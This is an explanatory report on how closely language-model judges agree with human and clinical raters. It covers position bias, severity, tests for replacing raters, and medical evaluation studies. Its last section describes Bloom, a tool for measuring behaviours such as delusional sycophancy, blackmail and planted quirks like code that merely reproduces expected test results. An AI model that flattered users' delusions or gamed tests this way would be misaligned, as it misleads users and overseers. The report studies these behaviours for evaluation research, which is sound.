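Leaving out ties usually raises a judge's measured agreement with humans, because judges seldom call ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on 4.25 percent of single-turn queries, so it nearly always disagreed when a person saw no difference between two answers. The effect can be far larger when the judge produces the ties. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models compare search results in both orders and counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed. A Qwen model was right on 50.6 percent of pairs, wrong on 4.0 percent and tied on 45.4 percent. With ties left out, its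 accuracy was 92.7 percent. Rao and Callison-Burch coded 24 papers on model judges and found that few explained how they handled ties, refusals or "cannot assess" verdicts. Readers need that information, and the share of items left out, to interpret an agreement figure.

The ranking of the judges also changed with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, and 11 of the 21 judges moved by at least four places. Some of this is noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench were on average less than 0.01 apart in kappa. But the benchmarks also differ in what they measure, since MT-Bench tests agreement with human preferences and JudgeBench tests whether the judge picks the correct answer. Llama matched 84 percent of human preferences but picked the correct answer only 66 percent of the time, when guessing would get 50 percent. Neither ranking replaces a test on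 the flattery team's own transcripts.

### Position bias

A judge with position bias favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman and colleagues measured this by showing each pair in both orders, so a fair judge should pick the answer shown first half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points from that, while Qwen 3 8B, whose verdicts were highly repeatable, was 19 points away.

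A second measure is how often a judge changes its verdict when the two answers swap places. The median judge changed 9 percent of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17 percent on JudgeBench, where the comparisons are harder. Qwen 3 8B changed 37 percent on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 4 percent on both. Yang and colleagues likewise found that more accurate judges changed fewer verdicts, but MiniMax-M2.7, the newest release in their main comparison, still changed 14.7 percent on a benchmark designed to mislead judges. In 2023, GPT-4 changed about a third of its verdicts in Zheng and colleagues' test, though they had chosen pairs of very similar answers.

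A team can run every pair in both orders and count a win only when the verdicts match, which doubles the number of judgements. It can instead randomise the order, so that position bias averages out over many pairs, though individual verdicts remain unreliable. A fixed order is the worst design. If the flattery team asked which of two replies was more flattering and always put the old model's reply first, any position bias would look like an effect of the new training. A judge that labels one transcript at a time doesn't have this problem.

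### A test for replacing a rater

Agreement statistics don't show whether a model judge is good enough to replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a statistical test of whether it is. The test needs at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one human. For each item, work out what share of the remaining humans gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the person left out.
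2. Count how often the judge matched the others at least as well as that person did, and how often the person matched them at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's rate is higher than the person's rate minus a margin. The margin allows for the judge being cheaper, and Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 when it would replace crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts.
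4. Repeat this for every human, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For example, three pharmacists and a judge label 100 transcripts. The judge matches the second and third pharmacists better than the first pharmacist does on 12 transcripts, worse on 16 and equally well on 72. The judge therefore does at least as well as she does on 84 percent of transcripts, and she does at least as well as the judge on 88 percent. The judge wins this comparison with the expert margin of 0.2 (*p* is about 0.002) but not with a margin of 0.1 (*p* is about 0.13). A pass means that the judge is not much worse than a person. The margin sets how much worse the judge can be, so the team should fix it before seeing the results.

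The basic test can also fail badly when labels are rare. Suppose all three pharmacists flag the same 10 of 100 transcripts and the judge flags none. Each pharmacist matches the others on every transcript, and the judge matches them on 90 percent. The difference of 0.1 is well inside the expert margin, so under this test a judge that misses all the flattery beats all three experts. Calderon and colleagues offer a version for unbalanced labels, which the flattery team would need.

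Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models from 2024, and on nine of ten datasets at least one model passed. Results also varied within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, every model passed for features of colour, but the models struggled with features of shape. A judge can also fail because there is too little data. The judge in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, failed the test on 15 model-written answers, while Calderon and colleagues advise at least 30 items for the standard calculation.

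The test requires the same people to rate all the items, which is a practical drawback because crowd workers often rate a few and leave. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version without this requirement. Of the 20 datasets it uses, 11 would not have qualified for the older test.

Their method draws a random sample of items with replacement and picks three human ratings for each. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human and mixed panels, repeating the process several hundred times. The judge passes if the mixed panel's alpha falls by less than a set margin in at least 95 percent of the repetitions. By default, the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, the margin is 0.04, and the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above about 0.56. The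 judge that misses all the flattery would fail this test. The three pharmacists agree perfectly, so the margin is zero, and replacing one of them with this judge cuts alpha from 1 to about 0.47.

In simulations with known correct labels, the test accepted better-than-human judges 88 percent of the time with 100 items and 98 percent of the time with 200. It accepted worse judges less than 5 percent of the time. The simulations used four labels, and pass-or-fail labels need more items. One real dataset also had correct labels. On it, the test accepted 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

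Across all 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt. Letting each judge use its best prompt raised this to 95, but that figure is optimistic because the prompts were chosen on the test data. Results varied widely by task, with every judge passing on one set of restaurant reviews and none passing on a dataset about loneliness, where the human alpha was 0.90.

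Passing the test means little when the human raters barely agree with each other. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass by agreeing with the majority while contradicting a smaller group of raters. If the team cares about the views of a few teenagers on the flattery panel, it should run the test separately on their ratings.

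### Severity and halo

Exam researchers have long known that two raters can rank essays in much the same order while one marks far more harshly, a difference they call severity. In the preregistered audit *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) looked for this difference in 12 model judges that scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the human markers on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a spread of 219 points. Their correlations with the human scores were 0.50 and 0.53. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team that chose its judge by correlation couldn't have told whether it would score above or below the human markers. The human scores came from essay-marking websites that give no details about the markers, so it is unclear which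 judges are too harsh, but the spread between the judges doesn't depend on those scores.

Trained human raters differ far less in severity than model judges do. On four sets of English essays, two trained raters differed in average severity by about 1 percent of the scale, while the harshest and most lenient of 11 judges differed by 15 to 33 percent. Sunkavalli also found that the judges' standard deviation was 8 to 15 times as large as the raters', so the gap is not just a result of comparing the extremes of 11 judges with only two raters. Rewording the rubric considerably changed which judges were harshest on these essays.

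A judge's severity matters most when a score has to clear a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges. In the flattery study, a harsh judge would inflate the reported share of flattering replies. A small sample of human scores can correct the average offset, but not disagreements about particular essays. Running the same judge again doesn't help with either, since it mostly repeats its error.

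Judges may also show halo, where a general impression affects scores for separate qualities. For example, a judge might rate a reply as more accurate because its tone is warm. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that judges were at least as prone to halo as trained people, but it compared judges' scores on Portuguese essays with human scores on English ones. When he had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits, none showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. He treats the question as open. Scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the cheaper judges' median halo, from 0.31 to 0.16, so a team that needs separate scores for praise and for false agreement should request each score in its own call.

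### When the judge changes version

Human raters can drift as they tire or change their standards, and a model judge can change overnight when its provider updates it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity shifted in all five. The average essay score fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. The other three shifts were between 19 and 71 points. During the study, the provider also withdrew one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, before it could score the English essays.

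Agreement with humans changed measurably in four of the five comparisons. Sunkavalli had wrongly predicted that it would stay the same while severity changed, so that a team watching only agreement would miss the change in severity. But a change in kappa doesn't show whether scores went up or down, or by how much. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, and the smallest needed about 100.

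A newer or larger judge isn't reliably better. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up brought a clear improvement, raising accuracy on one benchmark from 46 percent, no better than guessing, to 62 percent. No MiniMax release differed significantly from the one before it. With a few hundred to 2,000 items per dataset, the tests could have missed small improvements, and two versions with equal accuracy may still make different errors.

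The flattery team compares transcripts from before and after a training change. If it scored the earlier transcripts in March and the later ones in June, an update to the judge in between could account for the whole difference. The team should score all of them with the same judge version in the same week, and keep a fixed set of transcripts to rescore whenever the version changes.

### Why good agreement can still give the wrong ranking

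The team's real question is which of its two models flatters more, and the table of 200 transcripts can't answer it. Suppose 100 of the transcripts come from the old model and 100 from the new one, and the judge's errors fall like this:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Humans flag | 14 | 6 |
| Flattery the judge misses | 8 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 12 |
| Judge flags | 6 | 18 |

The totals are the same as before, so agreement is still 90 percent and kappa is still 0.49. But flattery fell by more than half according to the human labels and tripled according to the judge's. If the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, it would have flagged about 14 and 10 percent, a change in the right direction but only about half the true difference. Unequal error rates can therefore reverse a difference between models, while equal rates shrink it.

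This pattern is extreme, but real judges do reverse rankings. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), model judges placed reference systems below every search system that used a language model to rank results, although human labels showed the reference systems to be better. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study, had five judges decide 4,000 contests among nine systems and compared the resulting rankings with one based on human votes. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, two judges put 34 in the same order as the voters, two put 30 and one put 21. Random guessing would match 18 on average. Price was a poor guide to agreement, since the two cheapest judges matched the voters more closely than the two larger Anthropic models did.

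A judge can also agree poorly with human labels yet rank systems reasonably well. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) included a baseline that assumed documents were irrelevant. Its alpha against human labels was −0.34, worse than chance, yet its ranking of search systems had a correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking. In *BenGER*, replacing the judge raised or lowered all the systems' scores but largely kept their order. Neither good labels nor a good ranking guarantees the other, so a team has to check whichever one its claim depends on.

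With only two models, the flattery team has no ranking to correlate, so it should have humans label transcripts from both and calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each. Its current sample is too small for this. If the judge caught 6 of 10 flattering transcripts from each model, the 95 percent interval for its sensitivity would run from about 0.31 to 0.83 on both, so its true sensitivity could still differ greatly between them.

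## How well judges match experts on health and other specialist work

Much of the evidence on how model judges compare with experts comes from medicine, where expert time is expensive and a wrong verdict can harm a patient. Two 2026 studies, one in Rwanda and one in Germany, found that judges fell well short of clinicians, but several other studies found that judges agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other.

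### Five judges and six clinicians in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used questions that Rwandan community health workers wrote to simulate requests for clinical advice. Five language models and local clinicians answered them. Six Rwandan general practitioners then rated about 3,000 answers to 524 of the questions from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria. The criteria included agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information, likelihood of harm, understanding of the local context and potential for demographic bias. Two clinicians scored each answer separately, then discussed any scores more than one point apart, with a third clinician supervising.

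Five models scored the same answers: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS and MedGemma, a Google model with extra medical training. Each received the full rubric, four examples of human scores and an instruction not to let length affect its ratings.

Williams and colleagues set a rule for equivalence in advance. A judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was at least 95 percent likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs. It was lenient if its average was at least 95 percent likely to be more than 0.2 points higher than theirs, and harsh if it was at least 95 percent likely to be more than 0.2 points lower. Any other result was inconclusive.

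Claude came closest to the experts, with equivalent ratings on 4 of the 11 criteria. MedGemma was equivalent on 3, Gemini on 1 and GPT-OSS on none. GPT-5 was equivalent on 2 in the paper's results section but on 1 in its discussion. Gemini was too lenient on 8 criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on 8.

Combining the judges into a jury helped only a little. The best jury, a weighted average of Claude, Gemini and MedGemma, was equivalent on 5 criteria, one more than Claude alone. This gain may be overstated, because Williams and colleagues tested the jury against the same clinicians' scores they had used to choose the weights. A plain average of all five judges was equivalent on only 1 criterion.

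Every judge and jury failed on demographic bias. The clinicians saw some potential for bias in the answers, though they did not always agree on where. The judges gave almost every answer a perfect score. Correcting for the judges' severity doesn't help, because scores that hardly vary don't show which answers are biased. The judges did not have this problem on a related criterion, understanding of the local context.

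The equivalence rule tests only average severity, so a judge that scattered its scores at random around the right average would pass. On individual answers, the average kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. Agreement between clinicians was low even though they had already discussed their largest disagreements.

The clinicians also tended to score human-written answers higher than models' answers, with an odds ratio of 2.65. Among the model judges, Gemini showed the largest preference for its own family's answers, with an odds ratio of 1.66. The clinicians' higher scores for human-written answers may reflect favouritism, or the local clinicians who wrote those answers may have suited them better to Rwanda. The odds ratio can't separate the two explanations. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model judge may disagree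 with clinicians because the judge is right, which a study without an objective standard can't rule out.

A clinician's rating of one answer cost $9.17, and a rating from Claude, the most expensive model judge, cost about $0.12. At those rates, rating 3,000 answers would cost about $27,500 with clinicians and $360 with Claude.

### Replacing the panel in a German hospital

A hospital can't tell from agreement figures which of its decisions would change if it used a judge. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. In a substitution analysis, they replaced each decision by a panel of clinicians with the judge's and counted the changes.

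The clinicians had rated four sets of German texts from University Hospital Essen. European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies, so Pakull and colleagues tested six open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 24 to 235 billion parameters. For each type of decision, they then used the judge that agreed most with the clinicians.

| Texts | Decision | Judge | Effect of replacing the panel (95% interval) |
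|---|---|---|---|
| 202 summaries of medical reports and nursing records | Score on each criterion | gpt-oss-120b | 57.2% of scores changed (48.5 to 64.8) |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries | Which is better on each criterion | gpt-oss-120b | 41.7% of winners changed (26.9 to 58.4) |
| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Does it contain a serious error? | Qwen3-235B | 10.2% of errors missed (5 to 18) |

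The first figure counts a 4 in place of a 5 as a change, and using a different clinician would also have changed some scores. Most judges were about as close to the panel's median score as a typical clinician was on the nursing summaries, but every judge was further from it than a typical clinician on the report summaries.

The direction of the errors is more worrying than their number. The judge scored the report summaries too high on succinctness far more often than too low, by a margin of 96 percent of items, and its average score was 1.31 points above the clinicians'. It also overrated accuracy in both sets and underrated thoroughness. A hospital that relied on these scores could choose a system that writes long, inaccurate summaries.

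Each pair of discharge summaries contained one written by a person and one by a model. The clinicians preferred the human-written text in 84.6 percent of comparisons and the model's in 7.4 percent, and called the rest ties. The judge preferred the human-written text in 66.3 percent and the model's in 33.7 percent, a ratio of about two to one, compared with more than ten to one for the clinicians. The average clinician agreed with the panel's majority 91 percent of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because each clinician's own vote counts towards the majority. The judge agreed with the majority far less often.

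On the patient letters, results depended heavily on the judge and the prompt. The share of serious errors found ranged from 13 percent for MedGemma to 90 percent for Qwen3-235B, both with a detailed set of rules. Qwen3-235B also raised many false alarms. A hospital could use it to select letters for a clinician to read, but the clinician would not see about one in ten serious errors.

The detailed rules, taken from the codebook used to train the human raters, made all six models less accurate on the summaries. Adding examples of human judgments improved three of the models. No prompt helped any model on all three types of decision, so a team can't assume instructions that work for people will also work for a model judge.

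Pakull and colleagues also emphasise that judges diverged most from the clinicians where the clinicians were unanimous. This result deserves less weight because their measure compares whole distributions of scores, so it penalises any deviation heavily when all the clinicians chose the same score. The judges' average error was slightly smaller on the unanimous items.

### Studies in which judges did as well as clinicians

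HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a benchmark of health conversations in which physicians wrote the scoring criteria. The grader decides only whether an answer meets each criterion. OpenAI checked its grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that the physician data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. They also report that agreement between two physicians ranged from 55 to 75 percent, as did agreement between GPT-4.1 and a physician.

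GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709, about the same as a physician. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians chose "met" 77 percent of the time, so a grader that always chose it would get about 0.44. But physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5 percent of cases, so matching a physician's score is a modest standard.

The check covers 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, averaging about 870 cases each. It provides less evidence about the criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

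Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested a judge on 1,285 exchanges between 112 real patients and a Mayo Clinic assistant that answers questions about operations. Two physicians decided whether each question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant had handled it properly, giving four possible labels. The judge followed the same steps, with approved clinical guidance in its prompt. It chose the physicians' label 93.1 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. Always choosing the most common label would have matched the physicians 69 percent of the time.

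The judge and the assistant both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the judge might have missed mistakes that it would also make. Overall, it was slightly stricter than the physicians, marking 372 exchanges as mishandled while they marked 357. It passed 35 of the physicians' 357, or about 10 percent, which is close to the share of serious errors that the best German judge missed. It wrongly failed only 5 percent of the good answers, often because it required a more specific reply than the physicians did. Collaco and colleagues refined the prompt on 132 simulated questions and then left it unchanged for the real patients, which makes the result more credible.

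*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* tested model judges on summaries of patients' records, using PDSQI-9, a rubric of nine qualities such as accuracy and thoroughness. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in medicine, that o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854). It took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician.

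The German summaries were rated with an adapted version of the same rubric, and pooled agreement was also fairly high, at 0.62 to 0.87 on Gwet's coefficient. Pakull and colleagues weighted disagreements by the square of their size. On a five-point scale, a one-point difference then loses only 1/16 of the credit for a match, so a judge that was one point off on every item would still score 94 percent before the correction for chance. A judge can therefore show high agreement even when many of its scores differ from the experts' scores. The favourable and unfavourable studies differ partly because they measured different things.

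*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement between model judges and an ophthalmologist depended on the criterion. Two models, with a third to break ties, judged answers to questions that people had posted on YouTube about eye problems. A senior ophthalmologist and a trainee rated 640 of the same answers. The kappa between the models' final ratings and the senior ophthalmologist's was 0.788 for accuracy, 0.791 for empathy and 0.436 for completeness. Between the two doctors, it was 0.664, 0.650 and 0.572 respectively.

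The senior ophthalmologist had also written the reference answers that the judge used, which may have raised its agreement with him. That can't explain the whole result, because on accuracy and empathy the judge also agreed with the trainee more than the two doctors agreed with each other.

Bulla and colleagues chose the 640 answers so that the judge had failed about half, which meant the sample included far more errors than usual. The judge and the ophthalmologist disagreed on the accuracy of 10.5 percent of the answers. If those disagreements were split evenly between answers the judge had passed and answers it had failed, the ophthalmologist rejected about one in ten of those it had passed. The judge's rating of GPT 5.2 as nearly 100 percent accurate across the full set is therefore probably too high, although the judge may wrongly pass a smaller share of answers from the best models.

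### General scales and questions about one case

The agreement figures below use different statistics, so they can be compared only within a row. MedHELM is a large medical benchmark in which a jury of models scores accuracy, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5. Borgohain and Mariathas report the MedHELM figures.

| Comparison | Statistic | Judge and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
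| HealthBench, 34 yes-or-no criteria | Agreement | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| Eye questions, accuracy (yes or no) | Kappa | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Eye questions, empathy (3 levels) | Kappa | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Eye questions, completeness (3 levels) | Kappa | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| MedHELM, three general scales | Intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Rwanda, 11 general scales | Kappa | 0.22 | 0.32 |

How finely the rubric divides the task probably explains some of the spread in agreement. To score "alignment with medical consensus" from 1 to 5, a rater has to work out what a good answer would contain, notice what is wrong or missing, decide how serious it is and turn that into a number. Two careful raters can differ at any of these steps. If a physician has already written the criterion "states the correct dose", most of the clinical judgment is done, and the judge only has to check the text.

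Williams and colleagues suggest that the difference in rubrics is one reason why HealthBench's grader matched physicians on all 34 criteria, while the best judge in their own Rwandan study matched clinicians on only 4 of 11. But HealthBench compared agreement on individual answers, while the Rwandan study compared average scores. The studies also differed in judge, raters and setting, so neither shows what would happen if only the rubric changed. Having the same judge and clinicians rate the same answers with both kinds of rubric would test this.

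Yes-or-no questions don't guarantee agreement. To decide whether a section contained an error, the German judges had to search all of it for anything that could be wrong. Physicians can disagree even on specific questions. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan and had pairs of physicians apply the criteria to the same answers. The pairs agreed on 75.6 percent of 911 judgments, for a kappa of 0.51.

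Some of this disagreement seems avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians' odds of disagreeing were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous as when it had no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the missing details could help, but perhaps not by much, since this factor explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

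A judge that only checks detailed criteria can also miss an error that nobody listed. In one experiment in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a model inserted errors into answers to HealthBench questions, and three graders from different model families scored both versions against the rubric. For every grader, the most common result was a tie between the original and the version with errors. A team could have high agreement on every criterion and still not notice that a model had started to invent facts. It should add a general question about errors, even if agreement on that question is lower.

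The flattery team could replace "How flattering is this reply, from 1 to 5?" with "Does the reply accept the user's claim that the costs are realistic?", but each of the 10,000 transcripts would then need its own questions. Models may be able to draft them. For the Japanese benchmark, a model proposed adapted criteria, and specialists rewrote only 4.4 percent from scratch. That task was easier, though, because physicians had written the original criteria.

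### What a rater can check in the text

Model judges do best when they are given the relevant evidence. Genovese and colleagues describe VeriFact, a system that checks individual statements in hospital summaries against the patient's record. It agreed with clinicians on 88.8 percent of short factual claims, while clinicians agreed with each other on up to 88.5 percent. The clinicians' work took 1,618 hours.

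Two other judges had similarly concrete tasks. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a jury of models checked whether key facts appeared in a clinical summary. Collaco and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.81 between the jury and a panel of physicians. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a judge decided whether a diagnosis was correct. A physician agreed with the judge on 96.5 percent of 200 cases, without knowing whether a person or a model had made each diagnosis. Most of the disagreements were about how specific a diagnosis had to be.

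Model judges can score empathy much better when given a definition of it. In an earlier study that Genovese and colleagues describe, five models judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions. Their average accuracy was 99 percent for grammar but only 49 percent for empathy. Bulla and colleagues defined the top empathy score as one for answers that explicitly acknowledged the person's feelings, which a judge can look for in the text. In their study, agreement was as high on empathy as on accuracy. They also used newer judges, so the definition may not fully explain the better result.

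Missing content is harder to classify. The older judges were only 68 percent accurate on it, and completeness was the weakest criterion in the ophthalmology study. But in Rwanda, the judges were better at noticing important omissions than irrelevant material, which almost all of them treated too leniently.

The same pattern appears outside medicine. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people used chatbots for three tasks: recreating a target image, writing a message to a recruiter and inventing funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results, and three people rated 54 submissions per task.

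| Task | Judge with the average of three raters | Two raters with each other | Expected for a fourth rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating an image | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Message to a recruiter | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Funny acronyms | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Morabito and colleagues compare the first two columns, which both average about 0.30 across the tasks, and conclude that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other. But an average of three raters, like a majority vote, is easier to agree with than a single rater. If every pair of raters has correlation *r*, a fourth person should have a correlation of *r*√3 / √(1 + 2*r*) with the average of the other three. The last column shows this value for each task. By that standard, GPT-5 did better than a person on the images, where it could compare the result with a target, and about half as well as a person on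 the other two tasks. But the message task had only 54 submissions, and its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.42, so the judge could be as good as a person there.

### Language and local practice

In Rwanda, the gap between most judges' average scores and the clinicians' widened when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English. It grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude. Gemini's gap grew by 0.10, but the uncertainty range includes zero. GPT-OSS's gap narrowed by 0.13 points. The gap barely changed for juries, which combine several judges, so juries may be more useful for handling a change of language than for raising agreement in English. This comparison covered only 108 of the 524 questions.

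A judge that reads a language well can still apply the wrong country's medical standards. Hisada and colleagues compared a machine translation of HealthBench's criteria with versions that physicians had approved for Japan. The adapted versions, for example, replaced foreign emergency numbers and American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones. On the criteria that changed, 17.7 percent of verdicts differed between the two versions, compared with 7.3 percent when the grader repeated the same grading.

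The 18 models ranked in much the same order on both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.817. The translation might therefore be good enough for a developer who only wants to know which model is best, but not for a hospital that wants to know whether a model gives correct advice in Japan, because some correct answers would lose points for following Japanese practice.

*ClinConsensus* (2026) avoids translation because its cases and criteria are in Chinese. Its judge had an average macro F1 of 0.826 against physicians' yes-or-no decisions, so a judge can agree well with physicians outside English when the rubric fits the setting.

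### Older and newer judges

Most of these results come from models that are no longer current. HealthBench's grader, the summary judge and all the judges in the Rwandan and German studies date from 2025 or earlier. The judges' successes, and their failures on demographic bias and succinctness, may not apply to newer models.

MedGemma, the only specialist model in either study, was not a reliable judge despite its medical training. It matched the Rwandan clinicians on fewer criteria than Claude did and, when given the detailed rules, missed 87 percent of the serious errors in the German letters. It was also one of the smallest models tested, which may explain these results.

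HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark based on clinicians' real conversations with chatbots, recommends a newer grader, GPT-5.4. In the experiment with inserted errors, the three graders all gave the same verdict on only 37.7 percent of pairs, even with a fixed rubric.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (November 2026) compared a new grader with three chief physicians who had not helped to write the rubrics. The physicians assessed 159 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts or each other's. The grader was acceptable if its macro F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95 percent confidence interval included their average. The second condition is too easy to meet with a small sample, because less data widens the interval and makes it more likely to include the average. Under the Rwandan rule, by contrast,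 a judge with too little data gets an inconclusive result and does not pass.

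## How well judges match humans on safety-relevant behaviour

Researchers who study flattery, deception or sabotage by language models seldom have a reference to check answers against, as clinicians often do with guidelines. The behaviour may also appear in only a few conversations out of thousands. Researchers use model judges anyway, because there are too many transcripts for people to read. Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, is a good example.

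### From a description to a rate

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, start with a written description of one behaviour and end with an estimate of how often a model shows it. One of their behaviours is delusional sycophancy, in which an assistant goes along with a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. Bloom has four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and any example transcripts, then writes an account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters.
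2. **Ideation.** The model invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, for example with a user who believes in telepathy with a pet.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user, and any software tools the scenario needs, in a conversation with the model under test.
4. **Judgment.** A model judge reads the transcript and scores the presence of the behaviour from 1 to 10. It also scores other qualities, such as how unrealistic the scenario was.

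The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or higher. Gupta and colleagues generated 19,200 transcripts, with three sets of 100 conversations for each of four behaviours in each of 16 models, using Claude Opus 4.1 at every stage. In Anthropic's announcement of the tool, the rate for delusional sycophancy was 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only a very poor judge would produce a gap that large by mistake. Smaller gaps depend more on the cut-off, since two nearly identical conversations may score 6 and 7, and only the 7 counts.

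### Forty hand-labelled transcripts

Gupta and colleagues checked the judge by labelling 40 transcripts themselves and comparing their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5 reached 0.47, o4-mini 0.27 and GPT-OSS-120B 0.23.

Forty transcripts are enough to rule out a bad judge. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent interval is about 0.74 to 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.1 and −0.1 to 0.5 for GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers finished the judge's prompt before labelling these transcripts, so they did not tune it on them. However, they had refined the prompt by fixing mistakes that the two leading Claude models made, and they acknowledge that this probably helped those models come out ahead.

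The sample is much weaker evidence about any particular behaviour. It covers 12 behaviours with an average of three or four transcripts each, so the judge could be excellent on blackmail and poor on sycophancy without anyone noticing. Gupta and colleagues also chose transcripts from across the range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation because a blatant case is easy to rank above a clean one. A well-behaved model would receive mostly low scores, which are harder to rank correctly.

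The judge's scores could also be consistently too high, which would raise the elicitation rate without necessarily lowering the correlation. To check for this, the researchers sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). The judge and the labels agreed most often in the low and high groups. In the few cases where one score was low and the other high, the researchers found no systematic error, but some of these transcripts were full of jargon and others showed borderline behaviour.

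The labels also came from the tool's developers. A high correlation therefore means that the judge applies their idea of each behaviour, which outsiders may not share. With only one set of labels, the correlation of 0.86 can't be compared with agreement between human raters.

Repeating the judgment doesn't fill these gaps. Gupta and colleagues had judges score 50 transcripts five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its scores, while GPT-5's varied a lot, but Sonnet 4 was not among the two judges that agreed most closely with the human labels.

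### Models with planted behaviours

A team can also test a judge on models whose behaviour it has set in advance. In instructions hidden from the judge, Gupta and colleagues told a Claude model to show one of ten quirks, such as treating inanimate objects as if they had moral worth. They ran Bloom on the instructed model and on the same model without the instructions, with 50 conversations for each and three repetitions.

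Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the unmodified one on nine of the ten quirks. The rate of defending objects rose from almost 0 to around 70 percent, deferring to users from almost 0 to about 44 percent, and writing code that merely reproduces the expected test results from about 39 to 87 percent. The exception was self-promotion, where the unmodified model scored about 65 percent and the instructed one about 57 percent when Bloom was given example transcripts. The researchers then read the transcripts and found that the unmodified model did promote itself about as often as the instructed one. If they are right, the judge was correct and the instruction had not increased self-promotion, though they reached this explanation only after seeing the result.

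This test comes closer than the 40 labels to the strongest evidence that ICH wants for a substitute endpoint, because a known change in the model produced the expected change in the score. It also tests the whole pipeline, including the scenarios and the simulated user, which can greatly affect the results. For one quirk, growing ever more cheerful, the gap between the two tested models' average scores fell from about 6 points to about 1 when GPT-5 replaced Claude Opus 4.1 as the simulated user.

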